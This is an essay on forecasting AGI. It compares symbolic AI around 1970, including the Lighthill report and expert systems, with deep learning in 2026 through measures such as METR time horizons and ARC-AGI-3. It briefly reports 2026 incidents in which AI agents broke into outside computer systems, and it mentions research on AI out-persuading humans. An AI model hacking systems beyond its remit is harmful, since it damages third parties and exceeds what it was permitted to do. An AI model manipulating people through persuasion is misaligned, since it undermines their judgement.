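Nobody had built AGI by 2000. Historians disagree about whether AI declined in the 1970s. The popular account of a decline begins with a report by the British mathematician James Lighthill.

### The Lighthill report

Around 1971, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted it to buy them an American computer. The council's head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluids, and McCarthy noted that he claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, cites an expenses estimate of 39 full days' work, for which Lighthill charged £12.60 a day.

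Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system, and building robots. He used "robots" to mean machines and programs, including SHRDLU, that imitated a few human abilities in a small artificial setting. He thought automation and brain research had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and that robot building had failed to connect the two.

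His main argument concerned general programs, which have to search through combinations of stored facts. The number of combinations explodes as the store grows. Programs got round this only when people put in a great deal of knowledge about one subject, such as DENDRAL's chemical rules or the formulas chess programs used to judge positions. Each success therefore owed much to human intelligence, and a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

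Lighthill added a postscript on SHRDLU because it had revived some researchers' optimism. He admired Winograd's thesis on the program, but observed that a large computer could only just keep up a slow conversation about blocks on a table. A forecaster in 1970 could have found most of these points in the work of Bar-Hillel, Wang and Moses, so Lighthill mainly contributed his authority.

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) printed Lighthill's survey alongside comments from four other scientists. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research with its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had most to lose, complained for years that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. Agar points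 out that Michie had himself drawn a very similar map of the field in 1964, and thinks Lighthill must have taken his from it.

Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) agrees and calls the steer "quite a strong" one. Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, goes further and says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar puts more weight on Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

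The council would probably have received a critical report whether AGI was near or far, so the verdict alone is weak evidence. Lighthill's arguments are better evidence because anyone can check them against the programs. His scepticism after roughly 300 hours of work is also weak support for Muehlhauser's guess that more than 40 hours of study would have made Muehlhauser himself a sceptic, because the steer suggests Lighthill may have been sceptical from the start.

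According to a much later overview in the online edition of Lighthill's report, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the next major British programme grew out of a meeting in September 1982. Lighthill claimed that year that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. A review written a month earlier casts doubt on this, because it recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

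### From general problem solvers to expert programs

In the United States, DARPA was asking for a more direct military justification by the mid-1970s, a change that had begun with the Mansfield Amendment, and responsibility for basic research was shifting to the National Science Foundation. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes one result. After ARPA's money for SRI's robot project ran out, Peter Hart, who had worked on the project, became known for PROSPECTOR, a program for geologists.

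Computer scientists also learned more about why search was so hard. In the early 1970s they identified a large family of problems, called NP-complete, that no known method can always solve without explosive growth in computing time. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, whom Haigh quotes, says the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning seemed to be NP-complete "or worse". This made a single breakthrough in search look less likely, but it doesn't rule out AGI, because a program, like a person, could often find good answers without solving every case exactly.

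Nils Nilsson, who wrote SRI's 1964 proposal, later recalled that AI researchers turned from general problem solvers to expert programs at some point in the 1970s. One reason he gave, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, was that building general systems was "very hard". MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections, was typical of the new work. A programmer interviewed specialists, wrote their knowledge down as rules and ran the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the programmer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and went back to the specialists.

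The Stanford group then removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the part that reasoned with them. Other programmers could load this shell, EMYCIN, with rules for a different subject. Like GPS, it still needed a person to prepare each new subject.

In the 1980s expert systems attracted private investors and several governments. One project, Cyc, tried to give a computer an encyclopaedia of everyday knowledge, which Bar-Hillel had thought hopeless. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now holds some 30 million rules but hasn't achieved what he envisioned. Most companies found expert systems too expensive to maintain, and by 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation alone had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. The market collapsed around then, and by 1990 there were a few useful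 narrow programs but no AGI.

### Was there a first AI winter?

Popular histories put a first AI winter between about 1974 and 1980 and attribute it to the Lighthill report and DARPA. Haigh accepts the collapse of the late 1980s as a real winter but says the earlier one never happened. In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Nilsson calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that funding fell, that the field shrank, and that AGI did not arrive.

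Funding for AI clearly fell in Britain. In the United States, some projects lost their funding and the elite laboratories faced stricter terms, but Nilsson thought the promise of applications kept overall funding steady. Nobody can settle whether he was right without yearly totals of American AI spending in the 1970s. Haigh also doubts that criticism of one Scottish laboratory caused an international collapse, since American science funding was already changing for other reasons.

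The evidence suggests that the field grew through the 1970s rather than shrinking. Haigh found that SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew about 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report and 23 per cent a year after it. ACM's total membership grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that books mentioned artificial intelligence more and more often through the 1970s.

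Neither measure counts researchers. A programmer could join SIGART to read its newsletter, and a book that mentions AI may be critical of it. The figures are also weak evidence about Britain, where the damage was worst. Still, SIGART nearly tripled in size in five years, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Haigh suggests that the story of an AI winter became accepted because most of the people who later wrote memoirs came from the few laboratories affected by the cuts.

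Only the third claim decides whether a forecast of AGI came true, and nobody disputes it. The other two affect how surprising the failure should be. If researchers had given up in 1974, we could learn little from twenty years without AGI about how hard it was to build. But the field apparently kept growing, so people went on trying, although fewer of them were working on general intelligence.

### Scoring the forecasts

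A common way to score a probability is to square the difference between it and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table gives the score each forecast would have received if AGI had arrived by the end of 1990.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 1990 | Basis | Actual penalty | Penalty if AGI had arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | Ordinary regime only | 0.004 | 0.884 |
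| 10.2% | Some weight on a fast regime, no net evidence from the signals | 0.010 | 0.806 |
| 15.9% | The same, with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 0.025 | 0.707 |
| 25.1% | The same, with a likelihood ratio of 10 | 0.063 | 0.561 |
| 50% | The RAND panel's date for a high-IQ machine, read as a date for AGI | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 90% | Near certainty | 0.810 | 0.010 |

When an event doesn't happen, the forecast that gave it the lowest probability gets the best score. Someone who had put the probability at zero without reading anything would have scored perfectly, so the ranking can't show who reasoned well.

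The forecaster added about 0.022 to her penalty by going from 6 to 16 per cent. If AGI had arrived, the same move would have reduced it by about 0.176, eight times as much. Over many such forecasts, she would do better at 16 per cent than at 6 if more than about one in nine came true. We can't tell from one failure whether the real rate was above or below that.

The penalty for a 50 per cent forecast was ten times the penalty for a 16 per cent forecast, and the penalty for a 90 per cent forecast was about 32 times as large. The fact that AGI did not arrive by 1990 therefore counts mainly against the confident forecasts. Scoring the forecasts for 2000 as well wouldn't provide an independent second test, because if AGI had not arrived by 2000, it had not arrived by 1990 either.

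Like Dreyfus, Lighthill was a sceptic whose forecasts were better on general intelligence than on particular tasks. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought nobody should expect a general system with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and that was right. He also expected AI to break up over 25 years as its parts joined other fields, but researchers founded a national AI association in 1979, and by 1991 ACM's model curriculum had made AI and robotics a core subject. He thought handwriting recognition looked "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

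### How little one failure teaches

The forecaster who accepted a likelihood ratio of 3 ended 1970 with a weight of 31 per cent on the fast regime. That came from 3,456 weighted fast cases and 7,642 ordinary ones. After twenty more years without AGI, she updates as follows:

1. The chance of twenty more failures is 33/53 in a fast case, which leaves 2,152 of them.
2. It is 313/333 in an ordinary case, which leaves 7,183.
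3. The fast regime's weight is now 2,152 out of 9,335, or 23 per cent.

Two decades without AGI lower the forecaster's probability only from 31 to 23 per cent. Even the fast regime gave AGI less than a 40 per cent chance by 1990, so its absence was not very surprising. On these assumptions, cancelling the effect of a likelihood ratio of 3 would take about 97 years without AGI, until 2067.

Allowing for the field's growth makes little difference. If the number of researchers grew by 17.2 per cent a year throughout, so that these twenty years contained as much progress as 80 ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio for the failure would be 0.59 instead of 0.66. The change is small because the extra work before 1970 would already have ruled out many of the more hopeful possibilities.

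This slow learning comes partly from the model, in which each failure lowers the estimated yearly chance and so makes further failures less surprising. If the fast regime instead meant a fixed 1 in 20 chance every year, the same twenty failures would cut its weight from 31 to 15 per cent. More definite hypotheses lose more weight when they fail, and a forecaster who was sure that AGI would arrive by 1980 would have had to abandon her view completely in 1981.

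The way symbolic AI fell short was more informative than the fact that AGI had not arrived by the forecast date. A forecaster in 1990 knew that researchers had largely stopped trying to build general problem solvers, and that their best programs worked only where people had written down the relevant knowledge. This was direct evidence against the symbolic method, and she should have lowered her weight on a fast symbolic regime well below 23 per cent. It was much weaker evidence about whether some other method might be fast.

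### The poll's fifty-year mark

The median answer in Michie's 1972 poll, taken literally, was 50 years, and 2022 passed without AGI. In 2015, Grace wrote that almost three-quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. That is now true only of the 42 per cent who chose more than 50 years. Grace also noted that participants in then-recent surveys gave human-level AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022, so the old median still didn't look absurd in 2015.

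We can score the poll by treating the share of respondents who expected AGI by a given date as a probability. The share was 27 per cent for 1992, a penalty of 0.07, and 59 per cent for 2022, a penalty of 0.35. The second penalty is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent always gets. These scores are rough because the respondents gave dates, not probabilities.

A missed date also doesn't show how large the error was. If AGI arrived in 2032, the median respondent would have been wrong by ten years over a sixty-year wait, which is very good for a forecast made in 1972. If AGI arrived in 2150, the cautious majority would also have been far too optimistic.

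### A collection of failed predictions

The best-known attempt to learn from many AI predictions together is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong describes the method in *AI timeline predictions* (2012). Sotala and others collected 257 statements about AI, of which 95 could be treated as predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey. If a prediction was about AI below or above human level, he used its date unchanged.

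More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and those that had already failed had much the same spread of timelines as those still open. Armstrong thought it would be remarkable if well-informed modern experts had arrived at the same spread as their mistaken predecessors, so he suspected that the same biases affected both. There was little sign that people choose dates they hope to live to see. Of the 37 predictors whose ages Sotala could use, only six expected AI within five years of their own likely death.

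The study also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, agreed and explained that his coding of the data had been misunderstood. People who still cite the finding to show that experts have no special knowledge of timelines are relying on a withdrawn result.

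The remaining findings have a different weakness, which is the choice of predictions. The collection counts Michie's whole poll as one prediction of 50 years, which leaves out the 42 per cent who expected a longer wait. Armstrong says the collection contains no prediction of more than 50 years from before the 1990s, but over two dozen people made one in Michie's poll alone. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

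Even a forecast that always puts AGI 20 years away isn't necessarily biased. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4 per cent chance every year will always expect an even chance of it within about 20 years. Her forecasts are consistent, but she should explain why decades of failure haven't lowered her 3.4 per cent. A better-chosen collection of forecasts might show that most forecasters did move their dates later. Good moved his between 1962 and 1970, and according to Muehlhauser few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

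### What one false alarm can say

A forecaster today might try to use symbolic AI to estimate how often an apparent new regime turns out to be real. If she starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, Laplace's rule gives the next apparent regime a 1 in 2 chance of being real. That chance falls to 1 in 3 after one false alarm, 1 in 4 after two, and 1 in 5 after three.

These figures depend heavily on her starting assumption because she has so little data. If she had started as though she had already seen five cases, one of them a real regime, another false alarm would lower her estimate only from 20 to 17 per cent.

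She also has to decide what counts as a false alarm. She could leave out machine translation and the expert systems of the 1980s because both had narrower aims than AGI. Perceptrons are harder to classify, since researchers abandoned them and later had great success with their descendants. Depending on these choices, she could reasonably count either one or three false alarms.

People study symbolic AI because it was a famous boom that disappointed, so it isn't a random example. A list of famous disappointments can't show how often booms succeed. To estimate that, a forecaster would need every field in which the same signals had appeared, including those that reached their goals.

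The case shows that the three common signals can appear together when AGI is still decades away. It can't test the five harder signals in the same way, because symbolic AI never fully showed any of them.

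## The same signals for deep learning in 2026

Symbolic AI fully showed three of the eight signals. By the same pass marks, deep learning had fully shown seven by late November 2026 and partly shown the remaining one.

| Signal | End of 1970 | November 2026 | Main reservation about the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick succession of new capabilities | Present | Present | Companies choose which successes to publicise |
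| Growth in money and computing power | Present | Present | Investors may be paying for hope |
| Confident expert predictions | Present | Present | Experts disagree by decades |
| Measured trend | Partial | Present | The longest series is mostly about software |
| One method serving many tasks | Partial | Present | Developers still train models for particular kinds of work |
| Tests not chosen by the builders | Partial | Present | Models do worse when people judge the quality of the work |
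| Earlier forecasts beaten and not missed | Absent | Partial | Progress has beaten cautious forecasts but not all the bold ones |
| Paid use outside the laboratory | Absent | Present | Customers mostly buy help with a job, not a replacement for a worker |

Several of these were close calls, and researchers disagree about what even a clear pass means for AGI.

### The three common signals

In the ten years to 2026, neural networks began to write working software, talk about almost any subject, draw pictures from descriptions and help prove new theorems. Some critics think companies have exaggerated the latest successes. Gebru and Bender (2026) argue in *Don't Be Fooled by This Summer of AI Hype* that the year's hacking incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, resulted from poor security, and that AI's new mathematical results were less original than they looked. Even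 if they are right, neural networks had already worked in far more than three unlike fields.

Spending has also grown. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. That is more than 3,000 times the 1970 budget of ARPA's computing office, adjusted for inflation, though some of the investment pays for ordinary cloud computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

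The amount of computing power now available is more informative than its growth. One leading AI chip can do about 1,000 trillion simple operations a second, which matches the highest of the three estimates of the brain's activity that the PDP-10 fell far short of. Such a chip would take about twelve days to do Davidson's 10²¹ operations, while a PDP-10 would have taken about 80 million years. These estimates are crude, and enough computing power doesn't guarantee the right program. But they gave a forecaster in 1970 good reason to nearly rule out AGI within ten years, and that reason no longer applies.

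Confident predictions are easy to find. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But most people in their circle expect extreme risks in a few years, not months. The circle is also small, so their predictions aren't independent.

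Experts outside it generally expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

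Half of 80 is 40, so the typical expert gave AGI very roughly a 40 per cent chance within 24 years. In Michie's 1972 poll, 27 per cent of respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years. The questions were different, and the institute's definition of AGI was demanding, but expert opinion seems to have changed much less since 1972 than the technology has.

### How METR measures progress

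In 1970 the best continuing measure of progress was MacHack's chess rating. METR has results for models released since 2019. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It estimates the times it can't measure reliably.
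2. An AI agent tries each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is 50 per cent.

Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80 per cent chance, so its 80 per cent horizon is 4 hours. These hours measure how long the tasks take people, and the agent may finish much sooner.

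In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, because the best models were reaching the limit of what the tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new results from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. But the human times for the new task suite are mostly estimates, so the recent trend is less certain than the earlier one.

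A model's time horizon also doesn't grow in proportion to its ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly any harder for them than 2-minute ones. A small improvement could therefore take a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours needed a much larger one. This makes some of the early growth less impressive and the later growth more impressive.

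Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that nobody has a scale of AI ability with equal steps, like the degrees on the Celsius scale. A forecaster can use existing measures to say that one model is better than another, but not how much better, which she needs to know before she can say that progress is speeding up.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has the same weakness but covers more kinds of tasks. Epoch combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The best score rose from about 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

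The pass mark requires five years of rising scores across many kinds of task. METR's main series is long enough but covers mostly software tasks, although METR found similar trends, at different levels, in other fields. Epoch's index is broad, but the scores used here cover less than four years. A strict judge could mark the signal as partial, but the evidence would still be far better than anything a forecaster had in 1970.

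### One model for many jobs

In the 1960s, SAINT could solve calculus problems but couldn't read STUDENT's algebra problems, and neither program could move a block on SHRDLU's table. A different person had spent years on each program. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as a single model that can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, build a website and check that the site works.

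Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, does work in finance and law too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that the model gave correct answers on all five attempts to 62.5 per cent of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. The exact scores deserve some caution because OpenAI supplied them. OpenAI's claim of breadth is much easier to check, since anyone with access can ask the same model for a contract summary and then a computer program.

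GPS came closest to this in 1970, but a person had to prepare every new kind of problem for it. Today a user can usually describe the problem in a few sentences of English.

Developers still do a great deal of preparation. They collect examples, and for coding and mathematics they use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and a computer rewards correct answers. They also adapt models for particular professions, as OpenAI did for lawyers. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that as systems learn more, the human contribution moves elsewhere, mostly to where nobody measures it. But the models also handle a huge variety of requests that nobody prepared them for individually. If every new field needed its own large training effort, this signal would deserve only a partial mark.

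OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to a 2026 report by Sherwood News. This is strong evidence that the models are useful. But customers pay mainly because one model can do so many things, whereas R1, the program that saved the Digital Equipment Corporation so much money in the 1980s, did only one job. A forecaster who has already counted the models' breadth should therefore raise their estimate only a little because of the revenue.

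### Tests set by outsiders

ARC Prize, a foundation that sets tests of reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its small games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best model at the time scored under 1 per cent. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, and 99.9 per cent with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory.

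OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* highlights the higher score and quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who says the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. MindStudio, a software company, points out that OpenAI compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. It adds that ARC Prize warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, and it still shows a very large gain in six months.

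The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber-attacks, and its results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) were ahead of the earlier trend. Its researchers also worked with Oxford on *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), which found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money.

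A test set by outsiders can still be flawed. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in software, and for a time it was the standard test of coding. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59 per cent of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. The faulty checks lowered scores and the leaked problems raised them, so it was unclear how well a score measured coding ability.

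Models do much worse on work that a computer can't mark. METR asked them to design new AI tests for its researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, though, one recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

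At Epoch, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the organisation's own tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In many fields, models now pass most of the tests that outsiders set, so this signal counts as present. A forecaster who thinks most valuable work depends on judgement could reasonably mark it as partial.

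### Forecasts beaten and forecasts missed

Katja Grace, who studied Michie's poll, also surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 about when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about another six. Nine milestones in the 2022 survey arrived earlier than expected, and none arrived late.

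The 2022 result looks one-sided because the earliest date those researchers gave for any milestone was 2024, so no milestone could have been overdue in 2023. Some of the nine, such as beating top players at poker, had also happened before the survey. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey are better evidence, because the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

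More recent forecasts have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. METR's staff were surprised to find that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, a result they published in November. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per cent that year.

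Bolder forecasts have done less well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group later graded its early predictions and found that events had moved more slowly than in the scenario. Zvi, however, thinks the speed-up at Anthropic is now several months ahead of the scenario.

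The results are mixed, so the signal is only partly met, which is still better than in 1970. But if Shannon was right that people usually underestimate fast-growing technologies, the beaten forecasts should not shorten AGI timelines by much.

### Why the parallel might fail

A forecaster who rejects the comparison with 1970 can cite all of this evidence, and can add that deep learning speeds up AI research, which symbolic AI never did.

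Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index to compare how fast its models improved before and after October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, and that AI accounted for most of the change by October 2026.

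Tom Davidson, whose model treats decades without AGI as evidence that it is hard to build, changed his mind after reading the assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a "strong update towards shorter timelines". He describes a loop with three steps:

1. Better models do more of the work of AI researchers.
2. This extra work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
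3. More research effort produces better models.

Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. So he became only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating once AI had fully automated the research. Davidson says that if AI did not cause the recent speed-up, the obvious alternative explanation is that AI progress has become easier to make, which is also a reason to expect faster progress.

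Optimists can also cite evidence from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These rates are far below those on benchmarks, but SHRDLU could do nothing outside its micro-world, a table of blocks. If benchmarks are micro-worlds too, today's models can already do a good deal outside them.

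### Why it might hold

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in his column *AI: great expectations* (1988) that in each AI boom people become convinced that somebody has found the key to intelligence, and he doubted that there was a single key. When he republished the column in 2025, he said the same thing was happening with generative AI and humanoid robots.

His history is also a warning to sceptics. In 1988 he was describing a boom in neural networks, which he thought had rarely achieved anything outside a computer simulation. Later versions of these networks now run the systems in the table. Brooks accepts that some early enthusiasts were right about the direction, but says they had no good reason for the dates they predicted, since success took decades more research and more than a billion times as many adjustable values.

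Most of the tasks behind the measured trend resemble micro-worlds in that METR designs them to be self-contained, with a clear goal and an answer that a computer can score. METR warns that the tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, and that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answer. Progress may therefore have been fastest on the problems that suit the method, much as Bar-Hillel said of machine translation in 1960.

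The investor and author Ramez Naam tries to measure the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's October figures supports his view. When the length of the task doubles, the success rate falls from 46 to 35 per cent, which cuts the odds of success by a little over a third. If the odds change at the same rate for shorter tasks, success reaches 80 per cent at about a quarter of an hour. The odds fall more slowly with task length than in the example with the 16-hour horizon, which suggests that agents often fail at real work for reasons other than its length.

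A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so agents would close it in about 18 months if their performance on real work improved as fast as it does on METR's benchmark. Naam's more important claim is that it improves more slowly, because the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. Four months is a short period, and he adjusted the OpenAI figures to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, so a longer record could change the result.

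Sceptics also object that the companies control much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says much of that material could be interpreted in more than one way. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right, because speeding up some tasks doesn't remove other delays, but the difference shows why a forecaster shouldn't rely on employees' reports.

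Not everyone accepts that AI caused the speed-up, either. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Franco and colleagues suspect that benchmark curves can't show whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget".

Even a reliable trend may not lead to AGI, as the history of computer chess shows. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's benchmark the best one available for "extrapolating to very capable AIs". A good part of the case for very short timelines therefore depends on how far one measure of software skill applies to other work.

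### Which signals separate the two periods

The three common signals don't distinguish 1970 from 2026. Computing power is a partial exception because the amount now available has removed an obstacle, but its growth was just as striking in the 1960s.

The clearest difference between the two periods is that one system now does many kinds of work. The best argument against the programs of the 1960s was that a person had to redo the hard part for each new subject. That argument is much weaker against a model that takes instructions in English and attempts almost any task. Paid use also differs between the periods, but largely because of this versatility.

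The measured trend is weak evidence that AGI is near, since a trend can level off or continue in a direction that doesn't lead to AGI. But it lets a forecaster find out fairly soon if she is wrong. If the time horizon stopped growing for two years, people with very short timelines would have to explain why. An optimist in 1970 had no measurement that could have shown him he was wrong before his deadline arrived.

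Tests set by outsiders show a difference between the two periods only on tasks whose answers can be checked. The main disagreement is now whether skill at these tasks carries over to work that requires judgement. Claude Opus 5.5's improvement on METR's design task suggests that some of it does, while the results at Epoch suggest that a model can lead the benchmarks and still not be good enough to employ. METR has too few judgement tasks to show a trend, so a forecaster in 2026 doesn't have much better evidence on this point than one in 1970.
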